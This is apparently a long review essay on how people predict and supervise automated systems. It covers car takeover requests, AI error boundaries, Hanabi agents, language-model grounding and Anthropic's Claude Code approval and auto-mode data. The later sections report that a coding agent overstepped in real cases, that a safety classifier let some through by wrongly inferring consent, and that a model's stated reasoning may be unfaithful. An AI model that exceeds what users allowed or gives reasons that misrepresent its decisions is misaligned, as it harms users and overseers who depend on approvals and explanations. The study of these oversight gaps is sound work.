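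Eighteen of the 30 drivers preferred the robot that gave its reasons at once. Some said that asking for more information would be dangerous when time was short, while others found the explanations distracting. A car could avoid much of this conflict by explaining a planned handover several minutes ahead and keeping the final request short.

### Drivers who wait for the warning

If drivers come to expect a warning before every takeover, they may stop watching the road and miss hazards that produce no warning. Some evidence supports this concern. Hergeth and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the car more checked the road less often while doing another task. In a separate experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers were most satisfied with a 7-second interval, while a 9-second interval led them to pay more attention to the other task. Neither result shows that drivers missed a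 hazard because they knew when a request would come.

The more often the car fails without warning, the more the objection matters. Suppose, again with invented figures, that drivers who rely on requests handle 99 per cent of events that come with a request and 40 per cent of those that come without one. Drivers who keep watching handle 97 and 90 per cent. Relying on requests gains 2 percentage points on the first kind of event and loses 50 on the second, so it is worse overall if more than about 4 per cent of events come without a request.

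At Level 2, any display that leads the driver to expect a request is therefore dangerous. At Level 3, designers must make missed requests very rare. Making requests less predictable would not help at Level 3, because a driver reading her email cannot see the hazard.

Designers should also distinguish expecting a takeover at a certain time from expecting none before it. A driver told that "the motorway ends in five minutes" knows when to get ready for that event, but she may also wrongly assume that nothing will happen sooner and ignore the road until the fourth minute. Experimenters could test this by giving some drivers notice of a planned handover, then requesting an unexpected takeover two minutes before it. If those drivers respond later or less safely than drivers without notice, designers should weigh that drawback against the benefits of notice.

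### Simulators, repeated trials and short drives

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may feel less need to respond quickly. The direction of an effect, such as a handheld phone delaying takeovers, is more likely to carry over to the road than its exact size. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely, so the difference cannot be attributed to the simulators alone.

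Repetition probably makes drivers look better prepared than they would be in everyday use. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part under more than one condition. Researchers can balance the order of the conditions, as Liang and colleagues did, so that practice does not favour any one of them. But a participant on her ninth takeover in an hour still has eight recent ones to learn from.

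Average takeover times also tell us little about the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. Some researchers leave people who never respond out of the average, which makes it too low. Among those who do respond, a few take much longer than the rest. In one experiment reviewed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic averaged 3.52 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for response times, about 1 driver in 90 would need more than 7 seconds and 1 in 2,800 more than 10. A study with 20 or 50 participants is unlikely to include a driver that slow, and such curves don't account for drivers who have fallen asleep.

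Most participants also used the system for an hour or less. The drive in el Jouhri and colleagues' study lasted 30 minutes, and Ayoub and colleagues' whole experiment took about 75. A driver can learn what the chime means in that time, but such short experiments can't show whether she will remember it after three months without a request, or how she will respond after weekly false alarms.

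## Experiments with learned partners and language-model agents

Engineers write down the conditions under which a car requests a takeover, so a driver could in principle read them. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no such written conditions. Its users have to learn from experience where it fails, and what they learn may no longer hold after the developer retrains it.

### Learning where an AI goes wrong

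In 2019, developers mostly tuned AI advisers for accuracy alone. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could learn to recognize when an AI's advice was wrong. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin labeled each object "defective" or "not defective". The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

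The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn Marvin's error boundary, meaning the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. If the advice on an object is right with probability $p$, accepting it is worth

$$4p - 16(1-p) = 20p - 16 \text{ cents},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. With an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time, a worker who accepts everything earns nothing on average. One who knows exactly when it errs earns $3.20 per 100 objects.

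One worker's log shows how such knowledge develops. Marvin was wrong about small circles. The worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 objects to work out that colour didn't matter.

Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of errors, with 25 workers in each condition. Workers earned more when Marvin had a single weakness, such as red squares, than when it had two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns. But for a given number of visible features, they did better when the weakness took more features to describe, because the errors were then more specific.

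The errors also had to be consistent. In some conditions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern and wrong 70, 85 or 100 per cent of the time inside it. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time in all these conditions, but more slowly when the errors were less regular. When Marvin was also wrong 15 per cent of the time outside the pattern, the share stayed close to half.

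Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn such a blurred boundary, but the payoffs suggest another explanation. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's advice now earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, and sometimes lost 16. A worker who had learned the pattern might still have pressed "compute" to be safe.

The results probably also overstate how well people learn. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, but that quarter may have included people who tried to find the pattern and couldn't.

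### An update that undoes what users learned

The same group updated Marvin during another experiment, reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). Workers labelled 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent after the 75th. For some workers, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have been wrong about all blue squares before and only about small blue squares afterwards. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right.

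Workers with the first kind of update did better than those with no update. Workers with the second kind did worse than those with no update, although their AI had become more accurate.

The payoffs show how large the loss can be. Suppose a worker has learned the old boundary and accepts 80 of every 100 recommendations, all correct. After the update, Marvin is wrong about 15 objects, and in the worst case all 15 are among the 80 she trusts. Until she notices, she earns

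$$65 \times 4 - 15 \times 16 = 20 \text{ cents}$$

per 100 objects instead of $3.20. Once she has learned the new boundary, she earns $3.40. If learning it takes her $L$ objects, the update pays off only after a total of $16L$. At 30 objects, that is 480, and the experiment ended 75 objects after the update. The finding that an incompatible update hurts the team is therefore partly a finding about how long people use a system between updates. A user who keeps the same version for years may well gain from the change, while one who gets a new version every month may never catch up.

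Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's correct predictions that the new version also gets right. They trained pairs of classifiers on real data sets, the old version on 200 examples and the new one on 5,000, without training the new one to be compatible with the old. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Ranking quality is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

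| What the classifier predicted | Ranking quality, old and new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Failure to repay a loan | 0.72, 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.40 |

Small neural networks had compatibility scores between 0.53 and 0.76. Most updates add far less data than the increase from 200 to 5,000 training examples used here, so these figures may exaggerate the usual disruption. Even so, they show that retraining for accuracy does not by itself preserve compatibility.

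A developer can train for both accuracy and compatibility by penalizing the new version for errors on cases the old one got right. In these data sets, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one made the new version noticeably less accurate.

An update can score high on compatibility and still be dangerous. In an example from the paper, a doctor has learned that she can trust a 95 per cent accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98 per cent accurate one that makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Suppose that 100 of her 1,000 patients are elderly and that all 20 of the new system's errors are on elderly patients the old system got right. The new system is still right in 930 of the 950 cases the old one got right, so compatibility is 98 per cent, yet it is wrong about one in five of the patients on whom she trusts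 it most. Bansal and colleagues also define a personal version of compatibility, which counts only the cases where a given user trusts the advice. This version would reveal the problem, but the developer would have to know what each user believes.

Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, studied one person working with two AI agents. The agents' joint work got worse when their models were incompatible with each other. A person in such a team can understand each agent correctly and still have to deal with disagreements between them.

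### Mistakes that a person would not make

Marvin's errors were unrelated to what people find hard. Language models and other generative systems show a related pattern, often called a jagged frontier. They fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at some that people find very hard, so a user who judges them by human standards will predict their failures badly.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people rely less on an AI tool when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed at one, three or five of them. Half of the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the rest saw it fail on the most complex.

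Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The software picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and did the task. Under this procedure, participants do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents, against 25 for those who had seen it fail at complex ones, but this difference could easily be chance. The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to do more harm because they make a tool seem less predictable. In earlier studies, people had also rated a system's accuracy lower when it failed at tasks described as easy.

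The response to the number of errors was also weak. Someone who expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration, and who cared only about her average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents over a range where these fall by 20. (Participants had to write the description themselves, and doubts about their own skill may account for part of this.)

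Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care more about how clearly they can see where an AI fails than about whether it fails where a person would. A calculator, for example, is very unlike a person, but people know what it can do. In their experiment, humanlike and non-humanlike patterns of failure were about equally easy to see.

This fits Bansal and colleagues' results, but the experiment does not test it directly, because an average bid can't show whether participants learned the pattern. A person who had noticed that the tool failed at simple diagrams should have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on how people form mental models of AI, notes that little earlier research has compared error patterns. The next experiment should probably vary how easy the pattern is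 to learn and have participants predict each failure.

### Partners that learned to play without people

A person using a machine adviser can check one answer at a time, but partners in a joint activity also have to interpret each other's actions. Researchers have often studied this with the card game Hanabi.

Two players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, each in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees the partner's cards but not her own. On her turn, she can play a card, discard one, or spend a token from a limited supply to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in her partner's hand. The team scores a point for every card on the piles, up to 25, and the game ends early after three wrong plays.

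Good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. Suppose the red pile has reached 1 and Ann points out Ben's only red card. She has told him only its colour, but he can reason that she is unlikely to use a hint token just for that, so the card is probably the red 2 and he should play it. This inference works only if both assume that players give hints for such reasons.

A program that learns by playing millions of games with copies of itself may settle on quite different conventions. A hint about red could mean "discard your oldest card", which only its copies would understand. The table shows average scores that Siu, Peña and colleagues collected from earlier publications for *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*.

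| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar AI partners | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | not given |
| SAD+AUX (learned) | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rules) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The conditions differed between studies, so small differences mean little. But SAD+AUX clearly plays almost perfectly with its copy and badly with people. The rule-based agent, whose rules draw on how people communicate, plays rather poorly with its copy and does better with people. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average score of 17 for pairs of people on a Hanabi website.

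Other-Play was designed to play with unfamiliar partners, so in 2021 Siu and colleagues expected people to perform better with it than with SmartBot, the best rule-based agent of the time, and to like it more. They recruited 29 adults, most of whom considered themselves experienced players. Each participant played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which, and answered questions after every game.

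Scores did not differ significantly between SmartBot and Other-Play. Participants nevertheless clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, and they generally viewed Other-Play negatively.

The questionnaire does not quite establish that people preferred SmartBot because they could predict it. The item meant to measure predictability was whether the agent was a "reliable teammate", but a partner can be reliable without being predictable. Players also reported whether they understood the agent's intentions, but nobody tested whether they did. How well they thought an agent had played was not significantly related to the score. There was also only one agent of each type, so something else about SmartBot may have made it more pleasant to play with.

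Scores rose in the second set of three games, so participants were probably still adjusting. A longer experiment might have shown whether they got used to Other-Play's conventions or kept disliking them.

The same group (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) returned to the question with 241 people in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They first measured properties of several agents without human players, then looked for those that predicted which partners people would prefer. The team's score was only a weak predictor. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) had 94 people play with another person, with a rule-based agent and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. Its purpose was to validate questionnaires about cooperation, but its design is also useful because the learned agent trained with a partner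 whose rules came from human play, instead of a copy of itself.

### How language models ground

Unlike a Hanabi agent, a language model learned from human writing, so it already uses most of our conventions. Because it bases each reply on the conversation so far, it can acknowledge a message, repeat a description or ask what the user meant. People do the same things to establish that they understand each other.

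It is harder to say whether those acts show understanding. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a model can seem to ground just by repeating words from its input. They cite two studies from 2026 which found that people and models come to use the same names for things during a conversation. This would be good evidence of common ground between two people, because each would have a reason for adopting the name, but with a model it may only show that the name appeared earlier in the text.

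Models also ask too few questions. Poelitz and colleagues report that Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 and 2025 that people and models differ in how often they seek clarification, and that models take little initiative in establishing common ground. Other habits make this worse, such as trying to settle everything in a single long reply and leaving the person to discover any misunderstanding.

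People may not compensate when a machine does less than a human partner would to repair a misunderstanding. In a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie, people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding when they believed their partner was an AI. Conversational software was much worse then, and users may have more patience with it now. But if both sides do less than two people would, misunderstandings will last longer.

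Models can be trained to use more of these interaction patterns. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which models adapted in this way collaborated better with people. The improvement presumably depends on which questions the model learns to ask. A coding agent could ask "Shall I go on?" after every file, for example, and still not find out anything about the nightly build.

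### A puzzle for two

Poelitz and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Harvard wanted a task that people and models could not complete without common ground, so they adapted a puzzle from earlier research on human pairs. A Helper sees a target pattern of four pieces. A Worker has 24 pieces, many of them similar, and has to recreate the pattern from the Helper's instructions. The two communicate by typing.

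Forty people in the UK each did a practice puzzle and four others with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can process images. Half were Helpers and half were Workers. Within each role, half of the pairs had a shared view, in which the Helper received a picture of the Worker's progress whenever the Worker reported a move. In the other pairs, the Helper saw only the messages. The puzzles reused the same pieces in new arrangements, so a pair could agree on names for them and save effort later.

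Pairs with a shared view of the work completed significantly more puzzles correctly, as human pairs had in earlier research. Most other expectations based on research on people were not met. Accuracy did not improve from one puzzle to the next in either condition. Pairs without a shared view did not write more to compensate, and they asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer corrections than pairs with one.

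The messages suggest why. In one exchange without a shared view, a human Worker placed a piece and asked whether it was right. The model replied that it couldn't see the Worker's progress, then went straight to the next instruction. A human Helper would probably have asked what the Worker had in front of her. After a few replies like that, people might understandably stop asking and just type "done".

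The model also failed to carry corrections over from one puzzle to the next. One Helper told it to place a cream piece with horizontal lines, then had to tell it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. When the piece came up again in the next puzzle, the Helper had to repeat the correction. The Helper had not mentioned rotation this time, so the model was not strictly wrong, but a human partner would have drawn on the earlier exchange and at least asked whether to rotate the piece again. Mirsky and colleagues describe the general problem that a model can give a plausible account of what a person intends without keeping that account consistent or revising it when new evidence arrives.

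People did most of the adapting. The model moved pieces with a small programming language in which every piece had a number, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Human Helpers began to use them too, in instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This made the instructions short and exact, but the Helpers had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. The model kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" where a person would soon have written "the checkerboard".

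The programmer who gets the coding agent's message "Done, the project is tidy" is like a Helper without a shared view. The puzzle results suggest that he should not count on conversation to reveal a mistake. A list of changed files would help more, because he could compare the agent's actions with his intention even if neither of them asked a question.

There were only ten people in each combination of role and view, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The study had no human pairs of its own, and its expectations come from older experiments. Many of those used spoken conversation, so some of the differences may be due to typing. Another language model, GPT-5.2, sorted the messages into clarifications, corrections and so on, which could have introduced errors.

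The most important limit is that Poelitz and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1, and they expect other models to behave differently. A newer model might well ask the Worker to describe the board. The results justify running the test on current models, but they are a poor basis for predicting how those models will do.

### Seeing the plan first

A shared view reveals a mistake after the Worker has made it, which is too late if the mistake is deleting a folder. Many agents can instead show their plan before carrying it out, and some let the user edit it.

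Editing a plan can make the result better or worse. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent's plan is wrong, $h$ the chance that the user finds and mends a wrong plan, and $b$ the chance that she spoils a correct one. The task then succeeds with probability

$$(1-q)(1-b) + qh,$$

so editing helps only if $qh$ is greater than $(1-q)b$. Suppose, with invented figures, that users mend 30 per cent of wrong plans and spoil 5 per cent of correct ones. If one plan in five is wrong, editing raises the success rate from 80 to 82 per cent. If one in ten is wrong, it lowers the rate from 90 to 88.5. An experiment with a weak agent could therefore recommend editing and one with a strong agent could advise against it, even if users behaved identically in both.

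All failures also count equally in the average. If the plans that users fix would have deleted data, and the plans they break only need to be rerun, editing is worth it in both cases.

A user may trust a plan more after editing it because she has checked it, or because it is now partly hers. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to include some plans with faults that a careful reader could find, as in the vehicle-selection experiments, and see whether trust falls for those plans. It would also help to ask users what the agent will do if a step fails, since approval requests tend to come at that point and a plan usually lists only the steps for when everything goes well.

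### Do a model's reasons predict its actions?

Language-model agents can also write out their reasons, often at length. The model generates this text in the same way as any other text, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its decision. Mirsky and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that a model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer. They add that explanations do not consistently help people and AI do better together than either would alone.

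Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it identifies what determined the answer. A common test is to change one feature of the case and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the coding agent says it marks folders for deletion because no other file refers to them. The experimenter renames a folder from "samples_old" to "samples" and changes nothing else. If the agent now keeps the folder, the name mattered, and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

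An unfaithful reason may still help a person predict what the agent will do. Suppose the agent actually deletes every folder with "old" or "test" in its name, and a project has 100 folders.

| | Name contains "old" or "test" (deleted) | Other name (kept) |
|---|---|---|
| No file refers to it | 30 | 20 |
| Some file refers to it | 10 | 40 |

A programmer who knows nothing about the agent and guesses that it will keep every folder predicts correctly 60 times. A programmer who believes the stated reason predicts correctly 70 times. A study that counted only correct predictions would find that the explanation helped.

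However, his 30 mistakes include the 10 folders that the agent deletes even though other files refer to them. Those deletions are the most likely to break something, and the stated reason has convinced him that they won't happen. The programmer without an explanation didn't expect them either, but he had less reason to feel sure.

Conversely, a reason may be faithful but useless for prediction, for instance if it applies to only one folder. Faithfulness and predictive value therefore need separate tests. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing the case and watching what the agent does. To test predictive value, they can show people the reasons, give them new cases, and score their predictions against what the agent then does.

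Bansal and colleagues saw a similar gap in the explanations available in 2019. Some described how a system worked but not when it would fail, and checking others took as long as doing the task from scratch. Bansal and colleagues suggested explaining the error boundary instead. For the coding agent, the approval request might note that three of the agent's last forty deletions broke the build, each time because the build worked out the folder's name as it ran. The programmer could use that information to decide what to check, even if the agent's account of its own reasoning was wrong.

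## Records of deployed systems

A coding agent can report how many of its deletions broke a build only if somebody has kept count. Companies that run agents, driverless taxis and automated cars keep such records, but most published figures come from the company that sells the system, which sometimes publishes them to support a decision it has already made.

### How people supervise a coding agent

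Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records of Claude, the company's language model. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the researchers could follow whole sessions in it. The second is a random sample of 998,481 single actions by agents that customers built on Claude. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the records, so they had Claude classify them.

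A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns took at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Turns like the one in the earlier example, in which an agent edits files for twenty minutes before it stops, are therefore rare but have become more common.

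Users can approve Claude Code's actions one by one or let a whole session run with automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 sessions chose it more than 40 per cent of the time. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5 per cent among newer users.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action beforehand and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but it could account for the whole rise in interruptions only if interruption rates differed greatly between the two methods. If sessions are equally long and only the mix of methods changes, users would have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns under automatic approval and 1 per cent otherwise. Experienced users probably also interrupt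 more because, as Anthropic suggests, they take on harder tasks.

The users who reached 750 sessions are also unusual. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached that number by mid-February had averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then. The records may therefore reflect the traits of heavy users as much as the effects of experience.

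### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. A user who knows a task is hard therefore has some reason to expect questions. The table shows the most common reasons for Claude Code's stops and for users' interruptions, again as Claude classified them.

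| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
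| To get approval before acting | 11% | The requirements had changed | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. Programmers could foresee some of the others, since they may know before starting that a job needs a password. They are much less likely to foresee that the agent will find two ways to do the job and ask them to pick one.

In a third of the interruptions, users supplied context or corrections, which is the repair that Clark and Brennan describe in conversation. The records can't show whether the user saw the mistake coming or noticed it after five minutes of wrong edits. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

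### What an approval request looks like

The stops in the table depend on the model's judgement, whereas permission prompts follow a rule in the software. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code by default asked before it ran a command or changed a file. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it, refuse it or tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command.

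Work stops until the user answers a permission request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user can't start a large task and walk away, because the requests keep coming. Anthropic describes no time limit after which silence counts as approval, whereas the first version of Friday, the office assistant, made the decision itself if the user hadn't answered within five minutes.

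### Two readings of 97 per cent

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts to approve commands when Anthropic first described auto mode, and 97 per cent by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Either users have learned that the agent's commands are nearly always fine, or they approve them without reading.

The approval rate can't show whether users catch dangerous commands. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that users refuse 3 per cent of the harmless ones because they want something done differently. They would then approve 96.9 per cent of all commands if they caught every dangerous one, and 97.0 per cent if they caught none.

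Better evidence comes from a test that Anthropic ran to supplement its logs. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent among testers who saw the request early in a session and about 5 per cent among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

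The fall from 17 to 5 per cent looks like the effect of habit, but five in six testers approved the command even early on, before they had formed much of a habit in the session. Some may already have been used to approving commands. Others may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared because the code wasn't theirs. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and this should have made them more careful, if anything.

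However, users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything they are shown. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command, and rejecting one may mean only that the user wants, say, a shorter version, so the gap between 39 and 3 per cent is not a reliable measure of attention. It still suggests that people save their scrutiny for the requests where they expect it to matter.

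Many users have also stopped receiving some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The 97 per cent figure does not reflect the trust or impatience behind these choices.

Most of the commands are probably harmless. In the separate sample of agents built by customers, Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of actions irreversible. A user who approves every command without reading it is therefore right nearly every time, but his trust isn't calibrated, because it stays the same when a command is dangerous.

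### Fewer requests, harder to foresee

Anthropic published the 97 per cent figure to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have run in this mode unless the user had chosen another setting. A classifier, run as a second call to a language model, allows or blocks each risky action. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

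The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the staged test. Anthropic also reports on real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the staged test, because users chose their own mode and only flagged sessions were included.

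Under auto mode the programmer gets fewer requests, but to foresee one he has to guess how the classifier will judge an action.

The classifier also has to infer what the user has agreed to. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it let 17 per cent through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it treated an earlier approval as permission for a similar action later. A human colleague could also misjudge what an approval covers, but would be more likely to check.

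### Thousands of dark traffic lights

Driverless taxis have no driver to hand control to, so they send questions to staff elsewhere. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, a staff member confirms what the car proposes or gives it advice, and the car does all the driving. A news report reposted as techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* says that Waymo's staff see live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect.

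On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went out across the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions, while other drivers swerved around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm this first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough for an answer to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told cars to park and brought them back in waves.

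Waymo does not give the number of requests or the length of the delays, but invented figures show how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally get 10. If a power cut raises this to 60, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly, because stationary cars send fewer new requests. If the cars had requested help at half as many junctions, staff would have received 30 requests a minute and no queue would have formed.

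Most models of when a machine should ask a person for input treat the time the person takes to reply as unaffected by the machine's decision to ask. That works for one assistant and one user. In a fleet, each car's request delays the replies to all the others, and a common cause makes many cars send requests at once. A rule that is sensibly cautious for one car can therefore work badly in a fleet of a thousand.

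Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. It is also giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. In effect, Waymo tells the whole fleet about a power cut once, so each car doesn't have to confirm it with a person at every junction.

According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

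### The transition demand

For cars that let the driver look away, rules specify much of the takeover request in advance. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) calls it a transition demand and distinguishes two kinds of cause. A planned event is known beforehand, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry, is not known beforehand, though designers can expect it to happen at some point. The car must issue the demand as soon as it detects an unplanned event or a failure.

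| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Keeps driving, and signals visually and by sound or vibration |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, and adds one the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre": hazard lights on, slowing to a stop |
| After stopping | Stays put with its hazard lights on, and the system remains off until the next engine start |

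After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane.

For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At speed $v$, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs

$$10 + \frac{v}{4} \text{ seconds},$$

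which is about 14 seconds at 60 km/h and 19 seconds at 130 km/h. A manufacturer could therefore comply by giving the driver 14 seconds' notice of an exit that the car has known about for an hour. That is less than half the time that Merat and colleagues' drivers took to settle their steering.

Drivers can also trigger a demand themselves by unbuckling the seat belt, leaving the seat for more than a second or using the indicator. Drivers who know this can predict the chime, but a driver who doesn't may think the car has broken down when the chime sounds as they reach for a bag on the back seat.

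The regulation is clearer about who controls what after the system switches off. The system must not switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so the driver regains control of both. This rules out confusion like that of the pilots who aborted a takeoff with the autothrottle still engaged.

### Few cars to keep records of

The original regulation came into force in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The newest proposals concern manufacturers' safety management and cars that cross into countries with different traffic rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). A UN working party backed them in September 2026, and the vote is due in March 2027.

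Manufacturers have made little use of the higher limit. BMW kept its Level 3 system to 60 km/h and offered it from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. The system cost around €6,000. BMWBlog's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said too few customers bought it. BMW's cheaper Level 2 system allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h.

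Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the technology chief of Mercedes-Benz now wants to skip to Level 4, where nobody has to stand by to take over, some time after 2030. The retreat of these two German companies doesn't mean that Level 3 cars have vanished from the market, and Post expects China to lead Level 3 development.

It also does not show that drivers disliked being asked to take over, since the price and the 60 km/h limit are enough to explain it. It does leave researchers fewer real takeover requests to learn from.

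### What the user expected

Every car approved under the regulation must carry a recorder that logs each transition demand and its cause, each time the driver switches the system off and how, and each minimum risk manoeuvre. With records from enough cars, researchers could count how many demands were planned and how many drivers failed to respond. Their estimates of response times would be rough, because each time stamp may be wrong by up to a second and the average takeover in experiments takes less than three seconds.

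The drivers who best predict takeover requests would be the hardest to identify from these records. Suppose a driver remembers that her exit is coming and takes the wheel half a minute before the car would have issued a takeover request. The recorder logs that she switched the system off, but the required entries don't include her position or the approaching exit, so her entry would look the same as that of a driver who took over because she was bored.

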